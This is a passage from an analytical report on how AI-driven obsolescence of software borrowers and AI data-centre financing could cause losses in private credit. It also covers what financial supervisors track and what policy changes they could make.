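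That survey is more useful for judging the threat to jobs than the threat to Halden. An airline can put an AI agent on its help desk and cancel 300 software licences without any employee using AI more often. The data are also from early 2026, and METR's trend implies a nearly sixfold improvement between February and November. Citadel Securities also expects the cost of computing to limit automation, because firms won't replace a worker with a machine that costs more. This limit is weaker for software, because writing a cheap competitor to Halden takes a lot of computing once, while replacing its customers' staff takes computing every day.

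Adoption speed matters mainly because of when the loans fall due. If borrowers lose customers to AI slowly, many will reach 2028 with most of their revenue, and lenders who can see that may agree to refinance. If adoption speeds up in 2027, lenders will see a year of bad customer renewals just as they decide. The worst case for lenders could happen even if companies adopt AI more slowly than it improves, as long as borrowers lose enough renewals by 2028 to convince other lenders that the remaining customers will leave too.

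### The Citrini scenario

CitriniResearch's memo describes losses extending far beyond software. It appeared on 22 February 2026, and Alap Shah of the investment firm Lotus Technology Management helped write it, according to Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*. CitriniResearch presents the memo as a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

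The blog post *Companies, sectors, countries and regions affected in “THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS”* (2026) describes a story in which the trouble starts with software companies. They lose revenue as their customers lay off staff and cancel licences, then cut their own staff and spend more on AI. Private loans begin to default in mid-2027. The real help-desk company Zendesk is among the borrowers that default, in its case on a $5 billion direct loan.

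AI agents then find their users cheaper insurance, travel and deliveries, which hurts businesses that relied on customers not shopping around. White-collar workers, who hold half of US jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending in the memo, lose their jobs or take worse ones. They spend less, so companies sell less and replace more staff to protect their profits. CitriniResearch calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Eventually lenders start to doubt the $13 trillion of US mortgages that depend on these workers' incomes.

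Share prices fell after the memo spread, and economists quickly objected. Claims Journal (2026) reported that experts at Deutsche Bank, Fidelity International and other firms called the idea far-fetched, and that a senior White House economist called it "science fiction". Cingari's *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (2026) quotes economists who argued that productivity booms have historically led to growth. The scenario depends on several links, some much stronger than others.

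**Job losses** are the least supported step so far. CitriniResearch's scenario had layoffs beginning in early 2026, but US unemployment was 4.28% when Citadel Securities replied to it. Campbell's *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, though governments and businesses should prepare for one. CitriniResearch's explanation of why AI might differ from earlier technologies is still reasonable. Displaced workers have always moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, and AI keeps improving at those tasks too.

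In the memo, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers lose $30 million of income, while its AI suppliers and its owners gain $15 million each. Citadel Securities objects that this income doesn't vanish. If the economy produces more, the rules of national accounting imply that households, businesses, governments or foreigners must be buying the extra output. Total demand would collapse only if owners and AI companies left most of their gains unspent and governments did nothing.

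The objection rebuts the claim that total spending must collapse while output rises, but it is less reassuring to a mortgage lender. Technology companies could keep total spending up by building more data centres, even as people who used to earn $100,000 in an office can't pay their loans. Higher dividends for shareholders wouldn't repay the mortgages of employees who lost their jobs.

**Mortgages.** CitriniResearch describes a product manager whose pay falls from $180,000 a year to $45,000 when she starts driving for Uber. If her mortgage costs $42,000 a year, it would rise from 23% of her pay to 93%. She couldn't keep paying, but if her house were worth much more than the loan, she could avoid default by selling it and repaying the lender in full.

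Most US homeowners are in that position. According to Yicai, the Federal Reserve's November report found that they had substantial home equity and that household debt relative to GDP was below its historical median. Overdue car loans were well above their historical median, so some households are already struggling. Home equity would protect lenders less if thousands of laid-off workers in the same cities had to sell at once.

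If unemployment rises by 6 percentage points and the newly unemployed owe 6% of all mortgage debt, they owe $780 billion. If a third of that defaults and lenders recover 80%, the loss is $52 billion. If half defaults and falling house prices reduce recoveries to 60%, the loss is $156 billion. These are rough estimates, and both could be too low because white-collar workers have larger mortgages than average. The mortgage market is 26 times bigger than the software loan market, but even the $156 billion loss is smaller than the worst-case loss on software loans, because a house is still worth something when its owner loses a job. Government-backed agencies guarantee most US mortgages, so they would bear much of the loss before banks did.

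Large mortgage losses therefore depend more on a fall in house prices than on a rise in unemployment. They would come with losses on credit cards and car loans, which have worse collateral or none, and with a recession that hurt companies with no connection to AI. An obsolescence shock could then turn into a wide recession like the one in Chernenko and Scharfstein's simulation, in which 37% of BDCs reached their debt limit.

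CitriniResearch assumes that governments respond late. But central banks would probably cut interest rates as unemployment rose, which would help borrowers quickly because private loans have floating rates. A cut of 2 percentage points would save Halden $12 million a year. Governments could also support household incomes, as they did within weeks in 2020, although rising public debt is reducing their ability to respond to shocks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026). UBS warned that a severe software downturn could limit funding for AI in 2027, which would slow the AI progress that caused the downturn.

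Each of these links could hold, but the scenario requires all of them. As an illustration, if there were a 40% chance of mass white-collar job losses by 2028, a 50% chance that those losses would seriously reduce household spending, and a 50% chance that policy would then fail to stop household defaults, the chance of all three would be 10%. The software losses at the start of the chain don't depend on the later links, so someone can reject the Citrini scenario and still expect lenders to lose $100 billion.

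### Would loans for data centres make up for the losses?

Lenders have also put large sums into AI itself. Borrowing for advanced computing exceeded $680 billion in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, and the outstanding public debt was more than $1.1 trillion, according to Federal Reserve figures in EconoTimes. The Bank for International Settlements counted another $200 billion or more of private credit loans to AI-related companies, which could triple by 2030, Bloomberg reported. If AI is useful enough to destroy software companies, data centres should be busy, so the same lenders might be repaid on their AI loans while losing money on their software loans.

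Investing in data centres to offset losses on software works much better for shareholders than for lenders. A shareholder in a data-centre company could make several times their money if AI succeeded, but a lender would get back only the loan and the interest. Suppose a fund has $100 million in software loans and $100 million in data-centre loans that pay 8%. If it loses 35% of the software loans, it loses $35 million, while the data-centre loans earn it the $8 million that it already expected that year. Holding both kinds of loan means that the fund has less in software, but the data-centre loans can't earn enough to make up for the software losses.

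Lenders could also lose on loans to both data centres and software companies. Good, widely available AI hurts software companies even if it is cheap, but data centres need customers who pay high prices for computing.

| What happens to AI | Software loans | Data-centre loans |
|---|---|---|
| It improves fast and customers pay a lot for it | Large losses | Mostly repaid |
| It improves fast but becomes very cheap to run | Large losses | Losses for weaker borrowers |
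| It improves slowly and demand disappoints | Mostly repaid, unless other debts cause trouble | Large losses |

The case in the middle row resembles what happened to telecoms companies when new equipment made old networks cheap to copy. A chip that does the same work for a tenth of the cost could make AI more of a threat to Halden and reduce the value of the older chips that secure a data centre's loan. Lower costs wouldn't necessarily cause losses, because demand might grow enough to keep the old chips in use.

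Large technology companies would absorb some of these losses. The Federal Reserve's November report found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had together signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, such as contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). Chip makers also guarantee the resale value of some of the chips that borrowers pledge to lenders. A data-centre developer with a weak credit record can borrow more cheaply if a company such as Microsoft has promised to rent the building.

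The $3 trillion is the undiscounted total of payments over many years, and the companies will get computing capacity in return for most of it, so it is not a forecast of losses. But the risk is concentrated in a few companies. If one of them had trouble paying its rent, many developers would risk losing income from their best tenant at the same time. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that the companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings forecasts, and that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes real demand hard to measure.

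Lichtenberg reports that business development companies (BDCs), life insurers, high-yield bond funds and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. Many of them also lend to software companies. If AI advanced fast but some data-centre loans also failed, a 20% loss on the $200 billion of those loans in private credit would cost $40 billion, on top of up to $175 billion in losses from software. If the crisis came from AI falling short instead, the safest software loans might gain value while the data-centre loans lost it.

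Either of the two bets can also hurt the other by making credit more expensive. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports Bank of England estimates that the largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026 and that their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. For the first time since 2006, investors demand a higher spread on hyperscalers' bonds than on the average investment-grade bond. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* warns that a lasting rise in spreads could make borrowing more expensive for private companies too.

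A sharp fall in technology shares in November 2026 was an early test of these connections. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week and then recovered part of it, but the Bank of England found little effect on broader financial markets. The Bank is more concerned about 2027, because it expects AI businesses to need even more money then, including from private credit and leveraged loans. Software companies will be trying to refinance loans due in 2028 at the same time.

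Even a successful data-centre boom could add to software losses by raising interest rates. The Bank of England thinks demand for AI investment may already be pushing up rates around the world. If that demand added half a percentage point to Halden's rate, the company would owe another $3 million a year in interest, which it couldn't spare once its EBITDA had fallen to $80 million.

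## What do supervisors track, and what can they not see?

AI could hurt lenders by making their borrowers' businesses obsolete, or by disappointing investors and leaving data-centre debts unpaid. By late 2026, official warnings dealt mostly with the second risk. Supervisors know less about the first, partly because its earliest signs are in customer contracts that they don't routinely collect.

### Which AI risk do the authorities mean?

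The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* most clearly separates the risks from companies' adoption of AI from those of financing AI infrastructure, treating them as different channels that affect each other. On adoption, it cites the software sell-off of early 2026 as a case in which new AI products made investors doubt another industry's business model. It also notes that risky lending is concentrated in sectors such as software.

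In the July report's scenario, however, Bank staff assumed that investors lose faith in AI's profits, US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters and corporate credit spreads rise by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about half of that through credit spreads. UK banks had already withstood harsher tests.

Halden might get into trouble in that scenario even if it kept all its customers. Its EBITDA would stay at $100 million, but refinancing its $600 million loan would cost an extra $21 million a year, more than its spare cash.

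In November the Bank of England put more emphasis on financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It said the weaknesses it had already identified in private credit remained, but trouble had spread little between markets. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported earlier that month that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw a greater chance of linked shocks. The committee kept banks' countercyclical buffer, extra capital they can use in a downturn, at 2%.

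The Federal Reserve's emphasis also seems to have changed. Its May report linked weaker investor sentiment to fears that AI would disrupt software companies. According to Yicai, its November report discusses AI in relation to share valuations, data-centre borrowing and technology companies' commitments, and covers withdrawals from BDCs separately, under funding risks.

Headlines about banks' "AI exposure" can obscure how much banks have lent to companies that AI might replace. The nearly $1 trillion of exposure that EconoTimes reported includes utilities and data-centre developers, so a bank could have a lot of this exposure but very few such loans.

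The ECB warned in its November review that disappointing news about the pace and form of AI adoption could hurt markets. It judged that euro area banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could lose money through their links with non-banks. Weistroffer's special feature on AI adoption in the same review covers companies outside finance, but it counts likely winners along with likely losers.

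The Financial Stability Board's May report, which covered private credit in general, proposed mapping the market, studying its links with other non-banks, helping supervisors compare their monitoring, and fixing data problems. These steps would help with either AI risk, but the need to map the market shows that it is still hard to trace a loss from a software company to the investors who would bear it.

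In its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund judged that the risks from private credit were contained, but called for closer supervision and better data. That assessment came almost two years before the software sell-off, so it is weak evidence about borrowers that AI might displace.

### What does the Federal Reserve's survey measure?

In the Federal Reserve's autumn 2026 survey of market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk. Past surveys have covered about two dozen people at banks, investment firms, universities and advisory firms. If 23 people answered this one, 87% would mean 20 people.

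The percentage is the share of contacts who mentioned AI, and each contact can name several risks. It doesn't measure how likely they thought trouble was or how much damage they expected. According to Yicai, they mentioned AI more often than cyberattacks or unsustainable government debt, but thought those two could have the most serious consequences.

Respondents also meant different things by AI. Yicai reports that many answers concerned high share prices, AI-driven cyberattacks and complex financing. None of these is the risk that AI will displace borrowers, so the survey is very weak evidence that investors expect software defaults. It is more useful for tracking changes in investors' worries. Mentions of AI, cyberattacks and higher long-term interest rates had risen the most since spring.

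### Which indicators would catch a company like Halden?

Supervisors use several indicators because each covers a different part of the chain from borrower to investor. Most of these indicators would not show Halden until late.

| Indicator | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loan spreads | How much investors charge for risk | Halden's private loan doesn't trade, so its spread stays the same until it refinances |
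| Interest cover | Whether a borrower can pay this year's interest | Halden's is still 1.3 when it can't refinance |
| Credit ratings | An agency's view of default risk | Many private loans have no rating, or one that outsiders can't see |
| PIK income | Interest that lenders record without receiving cash | Whether the borrower is growing or struggling |
| BDC discounts to NAV | Whether investors doubt a fund's valuations | Perpetual BDCs have no share price |
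| Redemption requests | How many investors want to leave | Repeated and inflated requests exaggerate the number |
| Bank credit lines | How much cash funds can draw and how much banks have lent | Which companies the funds have lent to |
| Sector concentration | How much a lender could lose in one industry | Software loans that a fund lists under another industry |

Market prices react fastest, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose a listed BDC has $200 million of loans and $100 million of debt, so its NAV is $100 million. If its shares trade 20% below NAV, investors are valuing the fund as if its loans were worth $180 million, 10% less than the manager's estimate. But the discount may instead reflect high fees, a smaller dividend or fear of a recession. Loan prices are just as ambiguous, as the software sell-off showed.

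Default rates and PIK income are firmer evidence of trouble, but lenders can delay both by changing a loan's terms. The Bank of England notes that owners can postpone a sale too. Some move a company from a fund that is ending into a new "continuation fund", which often has similar investors. This lets the existing investors take cash, but it doesn't necessarily test what an unconnected buyer would pay.

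A better measure for obsolescence would compare the debt with what a new lender would offer:

refinancing gap = debt due − (EBITDA × current multiple × acceptable loan-to-value ratio)

For Halden, this is the $376 million shortfall calculated earlier. Supervisors could add up the shortfalls for every large loan due in 2028. They already have many of the maturity dates and could estimate multiples from listed software companies, but they would need to ask lenders for most private borrowers' EBITDA.

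Supervisors could ask for renewal rates at the same time. When Halden's airline customer cuts its number of users, Halden's lenders may know months before the cut affects Halden's annual earnings or interest cover.

### Where do the data come from?

BDC filings are the best public source on US private credit. Each quarter, a BDC lists its borrowers with the interest rate, maturity date, cost and estimated value of each loan. It generally has 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends to file, and longer after the end of its financial year. If a borrower loses a large customer in early January, the public may first see a lower loan value in mid-May.

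BDCs and interval funds, which publish their holdings, have about 40% of US private credit. Private debt funds have 55% and don't publish loan-by-loan lists. Their managers report to US regulators on Form PF, which is confidential. Private credit managers usually file it once a year, up to 120 days after their financial year ends, so regulators might not learn of a problem that began in January 2026 until the end of April 2027. The form describes each fund's size, borrowing and strategy but doesn't list individual loans, so regulators couldn't use it to count how many funds had lent to Halden.

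Bank data are more detailed. The largest US banks, but not smaller ones, send the Federal Reserve a quarterly return on their corporate loans of $1 million or more, including information on borrowers' finances. If one of these large banks lends to Calder, the hypothetical perpetual BDC, the return covers that loan but not Calder's own loans to software companies.

Europe has a similar gap. The euro area's shared credit register, AnaCredit, covers bank loans to companies that owe a bank at least €25,000. Private funds don't report to it, so a company that replaces its bank loan with one from a private fund largely disappears from the register.

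The Bank of England can use transaction reports to see how much hedge funds borrow against UK government bonds, and for how long. It has no equivalent record of private loans. UK authorities are improving the reports that fund managers must file, which should help. So far, though, the Bank has had to ask private lenders to volunteer the information.

### The Bank of England's private markets exercise

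In December 2025 the Bank of England launched an exercise to test how private equity and private credit would behave in a severe downturn. Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), a Reuters story, called it the first of its kind in the world. The 46 participants are 17 private equity and private credit managers, 6 other asset managers, 11 banks and 12 institutional investors. According to the Bank, they include Apollo, Ares, Blackstone, JPMorgan, HSBC and the pension scheme NEST. The 17 managers account for about half of private credit lending to companies, both in the UK and worldwide.

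Participation in the Bank of England's exercise is voluntary, and the Bank won't publish results for individual firms. It wants to learn how firms' decisions interact, not whether each firm would survive. *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes two rounds. In the first, participants estimate their losses and say what they would do. The Bank then tells them how the others responded, and they can change their answers. Suppose ten managers each plan to raise cash by selling loans to insurers, while the insurers plan to stop buying. Each plan might look sensible alone, but in the second round the managers would learn that they need another source of cash.

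The first information, published in July, describes the market before any shock. The managers reported on more than 520 UK companies with combined EBITDA of around £40 billion. The companies' median debt was about 6 times EBITDA, compared with 5 times for US private credit borrowers in the Federal Reserve's data. Around half the funds had little or no debt secured on their assets. Just under a quarter of UK private credit was in vehicles that let investors withdraw periodically, close to the 22% held by perpetual BDCs and interval funds in the United States.

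Only about 5% of the UK private credit debt was due by the end of 2027, but half was due by 2030. The five-year scenario is long enough to test refinancing, which a shorter one could easily leave out.

In January 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the Bank of England to finish its stress test "as a matter of urgency" and to decide whether UK private credit and private equity were systemic, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*. The Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* defended the timetable, citing the burden on participants. In June the Bank said it would share first-round findings later in 2026. It expects to publish the final report in the first half of 2027, which would leave time to act before a large amount of US software debt matures in 2028.

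### Does any official test model obsolescence?

The Bank of England's scenario includes AI disruption as one part of a global recession. In it, trade breaks down, energy becomes expensive and computer parts run short. Investors also mark down software companies that AI threatens. The table compares the scenario with an obsolescence shock, using details from the Bank.

| | The Bank's scenario | An obsolescence shock |
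|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' revenue | Falls by 20% over two years | Falls for as long as customers keep leaving |
| Other industries | Revenue falls by 10% to 20% in most | Many are unharmed, and some gain |
| Interest rates | The Bank's own rate rises to 7%, then falls to 4% | May not change |
| AI progress | Slows because energy and parts are expensive | Continues or speeds up |
| After five years | Shares in the worst-hit sectors are still about 35% down | The displaced companies don't recover |

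Companies like Halden would do very badly in the Bank's scenario. If its costs stayed fixed, a 20% fall in revenue would cut Halden's EBITDA from $100 million to $40 million, less than its $60 million of interest. *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026), from the fund managers' trade body AIMA, called the scenario "deliberately very severe".

Even a severe recession scenario is a poor test of obsolescence, because it spreads the damage across the economy. Suppose one fund has 20% of its loans in software and another has 70%. If a recession costs lenders 10% of every kind of loan, both funds lose 10%, so they could look equally safe in a recession test. If an obsolescence shock costs lenders 35% of software loans and 2% of other loans, the first fund loses about 9% and the second about 25%.

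Tests of other technology risks don't fill this gap. The Bank's 2026 test of operational resilience examines a global failure at a cloud computing provider, according to *FSB* (2026), a digest by the law firm CMS. In an obsolescence shock, companies lose customers who no longer need them, rather than a service the companies still need.

Climate stress tests come closer to modeling obsolescence that hurts some industries more than others. In 2018 the Dutch central bank tested what would happen if technological breakthroughs doubled renewable energy's share of the energy supply in five years, making some older assets obsolete. It gave each of 56 industries a vulnerability factor based on carbon emissions, so some lost much more than others. The Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise, which covered 30 years, also varied the damage by industry.

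An AI test could use the same method:

loss in an industry = average loss × the industry's vulnerability factor

If lenders lost 3% on their loans on average and help-desk software had a factor of 10, they would lose 30% on loans to companies like Halden. The factor is hard to choose because a supervisor can estimate an industry's emissions but has no similar measure of how easily AI could replace its products. An industry average would also give Marlow's patient billing system the same factor as a tool that writes marketing copy. Many climate scenarios cover decades, while a useful AI test would need to focus on the three to five years before most software loans fall due.

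In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). If the test models only a crash in AI shares, it will leave out borrowers displaced by AI. To include them, it would need a second scenario in which AI works well and most other industries stay healthy.

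### What could supervisors change?

**Common industry labels** across funds would be the improvement that takes the least work, because managers already know what their borrowers do. A fund could report both what a borrower sells and which industry it sells to. Restaurant365 would then count as both a software company and a restaurant supplier, and an investor could look for either risk. But a label can't show whether AI could replace a product, and some companies sell both software and services. If rules limited software lending, managers would also have a reason to avoid the software label.

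Independent valuation would make it harder for a fund to keep an inflated net asset value, which benefits investors who leave at the expense of those who stay. An outside valuer has less reason to protect the manager's fees or reputation, but still has no market price to work from and may use the same model as the manager. The Bank of England reports that a UK review of private valuations found many good practices, but also found that valuation can involve significant judgement, especially under stress.

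Regulators could start with an easier check, comparing how different funds value the same loan. They can do this because most BDC software lending goes to companies that borrow from at least seven BDCs. They could ask a fund to explain any valuation that is more than, say, 10 cents on the dollar above the median. Apollo and FS KKR were 14 cents apart on Medallia. Managers might copy each other's valuations to avoid questions, which would make the differences less informative.

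**Longer notice periods** would give funds time to collect cash. Calder receives about $11 million a quarter from loan repayments in normal times, so six months' notice would let it collect $22 million before making its first $5 million payment. If it paid investors the NAV at the end of the notice period, they would also share any losses that came to light while they waited. But repayments slow down when borrowers can't refinance, which is when Calder would need them most. Nervous investors might also give notice early. The Bank of England says existing caps can already encourage this.

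International rules on this are changing slowly. The FSB revised its recommendations for funds with hard-to-sell assets in 2023. It plans to review by 2028 whether they have worked, but many of the software loans will be due by then.

Limits on fund debt protect lenders and investors from the same losses. A 33% fall in asset values wipes out the equity of a BDC at the current legal limit of $2 of debt for each dollar of equity. At the old limit of $1, it would take a 50% fall. The FSB's 2025 recommendations for measuring and limiting non-bank borrowing could support a stricter rule.

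The main objection to restoring the old limit is timing. A BDC with $100 million of equity and $120 million of debt would have to repay $20 million to meet it, leaving less to lend to sound companies. If loan values were falling, a strict limit could also force the BDC to sell loans. Regulators could avoid much of this by phasing the limit in and applying it only to new borrowing. BDCs near the limit would still lend less, but they wouldn't have to sell loans immediately.

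**Concentration limits** would have helped Melrose, a credit union that failed because of its taxi medallion loans, and would also help a fund with 70% of its loans in software. The case for a limit is weaker when the fund has little debt and its investors chose it for its software loans. A specialist may also know better than a general lender which products AI can replace.

A limit on each fund also wouldn't reduce the total owed by software companies. It would move some loans from specialists to funds that own less software, if those funds wanted them. If many funds reached the limit together, none of them could refinance a company like Halden, even at a high interest rate. A new limit in 2027 could therefore cause some of the 2028 defaults it was meant to protect lenders from, unless it exempted the refinancing of existing loans.
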